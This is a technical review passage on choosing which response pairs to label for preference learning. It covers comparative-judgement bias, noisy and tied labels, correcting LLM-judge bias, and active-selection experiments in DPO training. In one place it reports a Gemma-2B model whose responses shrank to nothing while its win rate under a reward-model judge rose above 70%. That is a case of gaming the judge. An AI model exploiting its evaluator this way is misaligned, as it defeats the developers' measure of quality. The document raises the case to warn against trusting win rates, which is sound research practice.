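Essays that win early by luck are paired with other early winners. Beating a highly rated essay raises their scores further, and winning half of these comparisons keeps their scores high. They are seldom compared with low-rated essays, which would beat them half the time and correct the error. The scores spread out, but the calculated standard errors stay small because the model predicts a near-even chance for every pair. Fixed-design confidence intervals are invalid for adaptive data because the pairs depend on earlier labels in this way.

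Bramley and Vitello then tested real examiners. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes how separate groups judged the same 150 GCSE English essays, one with adaptive pairs and one with random pairs. The adaptive group's reported reliability was 0.97, but a full set of comparisons among some of the essays lowered the estimate to 0.84. Reliability for random pairs was 0.72. Raising reliability from 0.72 to 0.84 normally takes about twice as many comparisons, so adaptive pairing may still have helped. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with outside measures of the pupils' work, which makes even the corrected advantage doubtful.

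*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that current penalties on the scores do not remove the bias, and that one company made its pairing less adaptive because of these concerns. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, describe another common measure, split-halves reliability, which compares the scores from two separate halves of the judgements. This check is safer if the pairs for each half are chosen independently.

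The problem is probably milder for a linear reward model because every label helps to estimate the same d weights, whereas an essay's score depends on the few comparisons that include it. Developers should still not judge an adaptive method by its own confidence estimates.

### Remedies for noisy labels

*Repeated labels* are more useful for detecting labeling errors than for improving the estimate. Under the logistic model, a second independent label on a pair gives as much information as a label on another pair with the same feature difference and logit. Developers should fit all the individual answers rather than just the majority. For a near-tie, a majority vote of three contains only 2.25 times as much information as one label, so a quarter of the information is lost. Repeats can reveal random slips, but not a bias that all the annotators share. On pairs with a logit of 4, two annotators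 should agree 96% of the time without slips and 80% of the time with a slip rate of 10%, and a hundred pairs would be enough to see the difference clearly.

A tie option lets annotators avoid a forced guess. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 extends Bradley–Terry with a threshold c. For a logit u, the first response wins with probability σ(u − c), the second wins with probability σ(−u − c), and otherwise the annotator declares a tie. When two responses have equal reward and c is 0.5, annotators declare a tie about 24% of the time, and each label carries 17% more information than a forced choice. Developers lose this gain if they mishandle the ties. Discarding them and fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model exaggerates small reward differences by about a quarter.

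Annotators also differ widely in how often they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, so some of them were probably missing differences that others could see. A single tie threshold for all annotators would fit such data poorly.

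If the pairs already have labels, developers can change the training instead. *PLC-DPO* (2026) gives DPO a tie state that weakens the updates from pairs with a small quality gap.

*Noise-aware selection* replaces p(1 − p) with the information under a more realistic model. For random slips, the formula above gives

0.64 [p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)].

*Beyond Labels* (2026) uses a BALD-like rule to select items for people to rank. When the items are words ranked by sentiment, the rule gives a neutral word such as "table" a low score, because people's answers would remain noisy even if θ were known. Entropy selection would give it a high score. The rule relies on the assumed noise model, so it cannot detect guessing that the model leaves out.

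Annotators can supply some of the missing information by reporting their confidence. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), on vibration feedback for touch devices, asks users how confident they are and weights each comparison accordingly. In the HelpSteer3 analysis, stronger stated preferences predicted higher agreement, which supports this approach. Giving an uncertain answer less weight also keeps more information than discarding it.

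Including random pairs in every batch helps when the reward is nonlinear. It also gives developers a sample for comparing predicted win probabilities with observed ones, which is the best way to notice that people guess on close pairs. This comparison does not reveal a bias that the labelers share. Detecting one requires labels from a more trusted source.

### How selection exposes a judge's bias

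Language models can label far more pairs than people can, but their preferences may differ systematically from people's. Du and colleagues study how to choose pairs for the model to label when a smaller set of human labels is also available.

Let p be the probability that a person prefers the first response and q the probability that the judge does. A reward fitted to the judge's labels is correct in the long run only if the average of

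(q − p) z

over the labelled pairs is zero. In a random sample the judge's errors may cancel. Selection changes the mix of pairs and can undo the cancellation.

In one example, there is a single feature and three kinds of pair, with feature differences 3, 2 and −1. People are indifferent between the responses in every pair, but the judge picks the first response 60% of the time, a bias of 0.1. If the three kinds make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the sample, the bias times the average feature difference is 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.7) = 0, and the fitted reward is correctly zero. If a design labels all three kinds equally often, this product is 2/15 and the fitted weight converges to about 0.115, so collecting more labels from the judge doesn't remove the error.

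Calibrating the judge beforehand does not solve the problem. It makes the judge's errors average out among pairs with the same predicted probability, but the errors may still be related to the features, and the calibration may not hold for the selected pairs.

### The information left after adjusting for the judge

Du and colleagues therefore estimate the bias along with the reward. They model a person's logit as z·θ and the judge's as

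z·θ + w·a,

where w is a vector of features that describe how the judge deviates from people, and a is an unknown vector of weights. A judge with a fixed preference for the first response needs only w = 1.

Some of the judge's labels now go towards estimating a. Let A be the information about θ if a were known, D the information about a if θ were known, and C the overlap between them. The information about θ that remains is

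A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

The overlap is large when changes in θ and a would have nearly the same effect on the judge's labels. Suppose one kind of pair has z = 4 and w = 2, and another has z = 2 and w = −4. The first kind has the larger feature difference, so a design based only on A assigns all of the judge's labels to it. Those labels give information only about the sum 4θ + 2a, so they add nothing to what the human labels show about θ. Assigning a third of the judge's labels to the second kind makes it possible to estimate θ and a separately. With equal numbers of human and judge labels in this example, ignoring the overlap makes the expected loss 2.1 times as large.

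Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), uses the remaining information in the policy-weighted criterion. They compare it with a *matched design* that uses the same criterion with A alone, which means choosing pairs as if the judge were unbiased, and the same final fit. In simulations with the three kinds of pair from the previous example and 960 labels from each source, the loss multiplied by 960 was 0.44 for NAOD, 0.52 for random selection and 1.16 for the matched design. The matched design did worse than random selection even though the final fit corrected for the judge's bias.

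### Seventeen judges on Chatbot Arena

The main experiment uses an archive from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. Seventeen language models had also judged the same comparisons. Du and colleagues tested every combination of five human budgets, from 32 to 512 labels, and three judge budgets, from 256 to 1,024, on 15 random splits of the data. They measured regret against a reward fitted to a separate set of human labels.

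| Choice of pairs for the judge | Regret (×10⁻³) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting estimate) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| None (new human labels only) | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Matched design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced regret by 29.1% compared with the matched design and by 18.9% compared with D-optimal selection. It did better than the matched design in 14 of the 15 splits. The advantage was largest for small budgets. Compared with the matched design, NAOD reduced regret by 50.1% with 32 human and 256 judge labels, and by 15.3% with 128 human and 1,024 judge labels. At the largest judge budget, with 256 or 512 human labels, D-optimal selection had slightly lower regret than NAOD, but the difference was within the noise.

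Entropy selection had almost three times the regret of random selection, and on average it did worse than the starting estimate. Judge bias is probably not the main reason, because D-optimal selection also ignores the bias when it chooses pairs, yet it had half the regret of random selection. Near-ties give little information about the length of θ, which is one of only two quantities to estimate in this experiment because there are two reward features.

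The differences almost vanish when measured by how often the reward predicts people's choices. NAOD's lead over random selection was 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.17. Regret also depends on the sizes of the rewards, so it can fall without many predicted winners changing. But the reference reward used the same human data that supplied the features, so part of the lower regret may reflect closeness to that reference rather than to people's preferences.

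NAOD beat the matched design for 15 of the 17 judges. As the theory predicts, the gains were largest for three judges whose bias was hardest to separate from the reward. There was no gain for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All the judges are open models from 2023 and 2024. Stronger judges may have smaller biases, so the size of the gain may not carry over to them.

### When the bias is badly learned

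In practice nobody knows the deviation features w, so Du and colleagues learn them from earlier pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. With m such pairs and n new judge labels, the expected loss is approximately

Φ/n + C_P/m.

NAOD minimises the constant Φ, but the constant C_P also depends on the design and may be larger for NAOD. Collecting more judge labels does not reduce the second term.

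A simulation with n = 960 shows how this can reverse the ranking. The table lists NAOD's loss minus the matched design's loss, multiplied by 960.

| Earlier pairs with both labels | Difference in loss | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 | Matched |
| 480 | +0.77 | Matched |
| 960 | −0.04 | No clear difference |
| 1,920 | −0.45 | NAOD |

Ignoring the bias altogether is even worse. In another simulation, a fit without any deviation feature had about 39 times the loss of one with the right feature, while adding one unnecessary feature raised the loss by only 9%. Too many features are also harmful, because if w can reproduce every reward feature, only the human labels contribute and the judge's labels add nothing.

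The Chatbot Arena test favoured NAOD because the deviation features were learned from 8,575 earlier comparisons, at least eight times the number of new judge labels, without counting those comparisons in the budgets. A developer who already has that many human labels could fit a reward to them directly, as Du and colleagues did for their reference. NAOD is more attractive when a developer has few human labels for the new prompts but can learn the judge's bias from an old archive, provided that the bias is the same on both.

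## Experiments that train a language model on the selected pairs

Most developers buy preference labels to improve a language model, so a more precise reward helps them only if the trained model gives better responses. Experiments usually measure this by the *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference response. The reference often comes from the model before preference training, in which case 50% means no improvement. In most of the experiments below, the judge that scores the final model also supplied the training labels, because human judges are too slow and expensive for dozens of training runs. In those experiments, a high win rate shows only that the model has learned what that judge prefers.

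### Early gains over random selection

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) choose prompts by how uncertain the language model is about its best response. For each response, they estimate the probability that it would beat a random response from the original model. They repeat the calculation with parts of the network switched off at random, which gives an upper and a lower bound. A prompt's score is the highest upper bound among its responses minus the highest lower bound. The annotator then compares two responses, the one with the highest upper bound and another chosen at random.

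The experiments used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, in eight combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results. The largest reported gain over uniform sampling was more than 13%, and the gains appeared mostly late in training. The paper acknowledges that the results are noisy because limited resources allowed few repeats. One dataset contained quiz questions for which declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. When it would have been wrong, the model trained on actively selected pairs declined more often than the model trained on uniformly sampled pairs, but both seldom declined.

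Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, repeated every run nine times, which makes their results easier to interpret. Their selection rule uses the reward that DPO implies, which is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. It picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, the opposite of margin selection. They reason that the model will be confidently wrong about some of these pairs, and that the model learns most from surprising labels under DPO. *CoAct* uses this rule as a baseline but wrongly describes it as picking the pairs with the smallest difference.

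In each round, they scored two to four thousand prompts, got 128 labels from GPT-4 and retrained the original model on all the labels collected so far. One model with about 0.8 billion parameters was trained to write positive film reviews, and another of similar size was trained to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows some of their win rates, measured against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for the posts.

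| Task and number of labels | Random | Largest difference | High-entropy prompts, then largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

With the first 128 labels, selected and random pairs give about the same results, because every implied reward is zero before training and the rule cannot rank the pairs. On reviews, 256 selected labels worked as well as about 450 random ones, if we interpolate between the random results. The lead over random selection then shrank from 6 points to 2. On summaries, the 4-point lead at 512 labels is about 2.7 standard errors. Adding the entropy step gave no consistent benefit, and Muldrew and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

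Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, found a much larger reduction in labels, although they trained only a reward model. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the finished system returned the one with the highest fitted reward. The baseline, *passive exploration*, compared two responses sampled directly from Gemini Nano. Their best method, *double Thompson sampling*, draws two plausible reward functions at random and pairs the best response under the first with the best response under the second. It matched the result of 30,000 passive labels with about a tenth as many. A larger reward model, fitted to Anthropic's human data, simulated the labels and evaluated the responses.

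Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested infomax, which picks the pair with the most uncertain win probability. It did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that infomax keeps collecting information about responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor. The D-criterion could have the same problem, since it measures information about θ regardless of response quality. The policy-weighted criterion would reduce this problem because its targets are responses that the trained model is likely to give.

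*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also uses Thompson sampling but trains the language model too, at sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. For three training objectives, it reports better results than earlier active exploration methods.

### Optimal designs in DPO training

None of these rules is an optimal design. Kveton and colleagues came closer with their weighted prediction variance for DPO, which they report was effective both in simulations that match their theory and on language models. Their guarantee covers only the errors in the logits. These errors can fall substantially with little change in which response the model prefers, as in the simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues.

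Han and colleagues first tested their policy-weighted design in a simulation with 12 features and 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. The loss on the training objective was 4–44% lower than with Dope, depending on the budget. It was 58–61% lower than with ActiveDPO, but they let ActiveDPO choose only one batch, so it could not learn from earlier labels. *ActiveDPO* reports better results than existing methods on several models and real datasets.

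Next, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using only 175 labels. In one test, they used the design to choose among 1,000 prompts with two responses each. In the other, they used it to choose one of the 28 possible pairs from eight responses to each prompt. The baseline used the first 175 prompts in the first test and the first two responses to each prompt in the second. This was equivalent to random selection because they drew new prompts and responses for every run. Over 30 runs of the first test and 80 of the second, the design achieved a better trade-off than the baseline between the sentiment score and the distance from the original model. This is the best evidence so far that an optimal design can improve a trained language model, though the model was small and the task was simple.

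A larger experiment used recorded human preferences from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The researchers reduced the features of Pythia-2.8B to 128 dimensions and used the design to choose 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs. GPT-4.1 compared each model's responses with the ones people had chosen, and the model trained on the selected pairs won more often than the baseline at all three sampling temperatures.

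This result calls for caution for three reasons. First, the baseline was the first n pairs in the archive, which combines different kinds of data. If the archive is sorted by kind, the baseline is not a random sample and may lack some kinds. Second, the starting model had already trained on the preferred response from every pair, including pairs the design left out, so the experiment does not show what a developer could achieve by paying for only half the labels. Third, each win rate comes from 500 prompts, which gives a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points.

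The budget also left the design little room to improve on random selection. A random half of the pool contains, on average, half of the pool's information in every direction. No half can contain more information than the whole pool, so the best half is at most as informative as twice as many randomly selected pairs. For the larger budget, the limit is 1.67 times as many. A budget of 5,000 pairs would have been a better test.

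### Changing the responses as well as the choice

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the language model generates the responses that annotators compare, rather than choosing pairs from a fixed pool. Han and colleagues explain that the aim is to make each training step on the preference labels point in the same direction as a step on the true reward.

Ordinary sampling from the current model does not achieve this. For small errors, a pair's contribution to the DPO gradient is proportional to the error in its logit times p(1 − p). The gradient of the true objective contains the same error without the factor p(1 − p). To cancel this factor, pairs must appear more often in proportion to

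1/[p(1 − p)] = 2 + e^u + e^(−u),

where u is the pair's logit under the current model. The 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current model. The exponentials correspond to drawing one response from a version that favours high implied rewards and the other from a version that favours low ones. If π is the current model and π₀ the original, the probabilities of these two versions are proportional to

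π^(1+β) π₀^(−β)  and  π^(1−β) π₀^β.

The first version lies beyond the current model, further from the original, and the second lies between the current model and the original. The change is mild with β = 0.1. For example, a response whose probability has grown 1,000-fold during training is about twice as likely under the first version as under the current model, before rescaling.

PILAF shows annotators more pairs with a clear predicted winner, while the D-criterion gives such pairs less weight. PILAF corrects the direction of the next training step, whereas an optimal design reduces the noise in the final estimate. Feng and colleagues report strong results for PILAF when developers collect labels in several rounds or continuously.

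*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) combines continuous training with infomax. The method updates a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current model generates sixteen responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks is used to find the pair whose win probability is most uncertain. For a question about a comment's sentiment, the most informative pair was "positive" against "neutral", while the least informative was two ways of saying "positive".

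The method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. But ordinary RLHF collected all its labels on responses from the original model, so the tenfold reduction comes partly from continuous training. Continuous training with randomly chosen pairs did worse than the full method, so choosing the pairs helped, but the researchers do not say how much that step alone reduces the number of labels needed. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labels and calculated the win rates.

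Infomax performed much better here than in the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues or Melikidze and colleagues. A likely reason is that the responses here come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer labels go to poor responses.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, but this figure is a guess, unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured. The projection requires extending the curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 labels to a billion, a factor of 5,000, so a small error in the curve's shape would greatly change the result.

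### When random selection does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested the version of Muldrew and colleagues' rule that includes the entropy step. This version picks the prompts on which the language model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, generating new responses throughout training. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples each.

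The judges included DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, the stronger Skywork, the safety-focused Beaver, and three versions of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge labelled the pairs and calculated the win rate. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training damaged the model's other abilities. They ran each combination of task, judge and model three times.

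The table counts the combinations in their detailed results. A large loss means that average benchmark accuracy fell by more than 9 percentage points.

| Judge | Combinations | Random had the higher win rate | Active had the higher win rate | Large losses, random | Large losses, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
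| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The results show no sign of a general advantage for active selection, though many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, probably the most reliable of the four groups, random selection beat active selection in every comparison. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where random selection reached a win rate of 85% and active selection 66%. When GPT-5 judged instruction-following, Qwen2.5-7B trained on actively selected pairs did no better than its starting point, with a win rate of 49%.

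Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may have one benefit, which is protecting fragile models from losing benchmark accuracy. On the harmlessness task with random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, it lost almost nothing. They found a far smaller effect for the other models.

The results only partly support this. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B showed nearly the same contrast on harmlessness, losing 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with actively selected ones. On instruction-following with the same judge, the contrast reversed, and Llama lost 9.4 points with active selection while gaining 1.1 with random pairs. Most of these averages have a standard deviation of about 16 points, roughly what one collapsed run out of three would produce. The totals in the table may therefore come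 from about six collapsed runs out of 81 with random selection and three out of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The collapses show how misleading a win rate can be. In one case, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from about 206 characters to nothing over 500 training steps, while its win rate with Beaver as the judge rose above 70%. Any comparison of selection rules should therefore include a test that does not depend on the judge.

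Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of selection and training, 181 seconds instead of 9 on one GPU. The extra time is a good argument against it when a reward model supplies the labels almost for free, but three more minutes of computing per batch would hardly matter if people did the labelling.

The results seem to contradict those of Muldrew and colleagues, but Oh and colleagues used about 10,000 labels, while Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768. Their method's lead on reviews was already shrinking by then. Newer models also start with more of the required abilities, and Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from such models already vary enough for random pairs to be informative. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a design gains little when the features are spread evenly, but Oh and colleagues did not measure how evenly the features were spread.

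Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, a limitation they acknowledge, and that rule is not D-optimal. It ignores which directions of θ earlier labels have covered, so it can select pairs that provide the same information repeatedly. It also prefers pairs with a clear predicted winner, to which the D-criterion gives less weight. Their results show that a popular uncertainty rule does not reliably beat random selection, which is a good reason to require a random baseline for any new method.

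### Filtering pairs that already have labels

*Less is More* (2025), by Deng and colleagues, is part of related work on selecting from pairs that are already labelled. A *margin filter* keeps the pairs in which the preferred response has a much higher estimated reward than the other. A *difficulty filter* discards the pairs that are hardest for the model to fit. Both filters can improve training, but they do not reduce labelling costs, because developers have already paid to label the discarded pairs.

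Choosing pairs before labelling and filtering them afterwards also differ statistically. A rule applied before labelling cannot depend on the labels, so the better response still wins as often as the preference model predicts. A filter applied afterwards can change that rate because it can depend on the labels. For example, in pairs with a logit of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time. If the filter discards half of the labels that favour the weaker response, the better response wins 84% of the remaining comparisons and the fitted logit rises to 1.7. For pairs with a true logit of 0.2, the fitted logit would be 0.9. The filter removes some real disagreement along with the mistakes, so the fitted reward exaggerates small differences.

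Filtering may still be worthwhile if many of the discarded labels are wrong. Suppose the model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of winning, and annotators record the opposite of their preference 10% of the time. About 14% of the labels will then favour the other response, and two thirds of those will be recording errors. The rule by Muldrew and colleagues is designed to find such surprising labels. It worked when GPT-4 supplied the labels, and in a small check GPT-4 gave the same answer twice on more than 90% of the pairs. With careless human annotators, many of the surprising labels would be mistakes, and it would make sense to remove them with a difficulty filter.

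A selection rule should beat random selection with the same number of labels, while a filter should beat training on every available label. If a filter keeps a tenth of the data and produces a better model, the other nine tenths made the model worse. This doesn't show that the developers could have bought only that tenth, because they needed the labels to find it.

### The main experiments compared

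None of the experiments in the table collected new labels from people, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. Only Han and colleagues tested an optimal design.

| Study | Rule tested | Source of labels | Baseline | Outcome measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | Prompts with the most uncertain best response | GPT-4o-mini | Uniform sampling | Win rate judged by GPT-4o | Gains of over 13% at best, but noisy |
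| Muldrew and colleagues | Largest difference in implied reward | GPT-4 | Random pairs | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Gains of 1–6 points on average |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Double Thompson sampling | Simulated by a reward model | Two sampled responses | Win rate of the best of 100 responses | About a tenth as many labels, with the language model unchanged |
| Asghari and colleagues | Most uncertain win probability, with continuous training | Simulated by a reward model | Ordinary RLHF | Win rate from the same reward model | About a tenth as many labels, partly due to continuous training |
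| Han and colleagues, film reviews | Policy-weighted design | Sentiment classifier | First prompts or responses | Sentiment score against distance from the original model | Better trade-off with 175 labels |
| Han and colleagues, Anthropic data | Policy-weighted design | Recorded human choices | First n pairs in the archive | Win rate judged by GPT-4.1 | Higher at every temperature, but the baseline may not be random |
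| Oh and colleagues | High-entropy prompts, then largest difference in implied reward | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs | Win rate and benchmark accuracy | No consistent gain, at 20.2 times the time per cycle |
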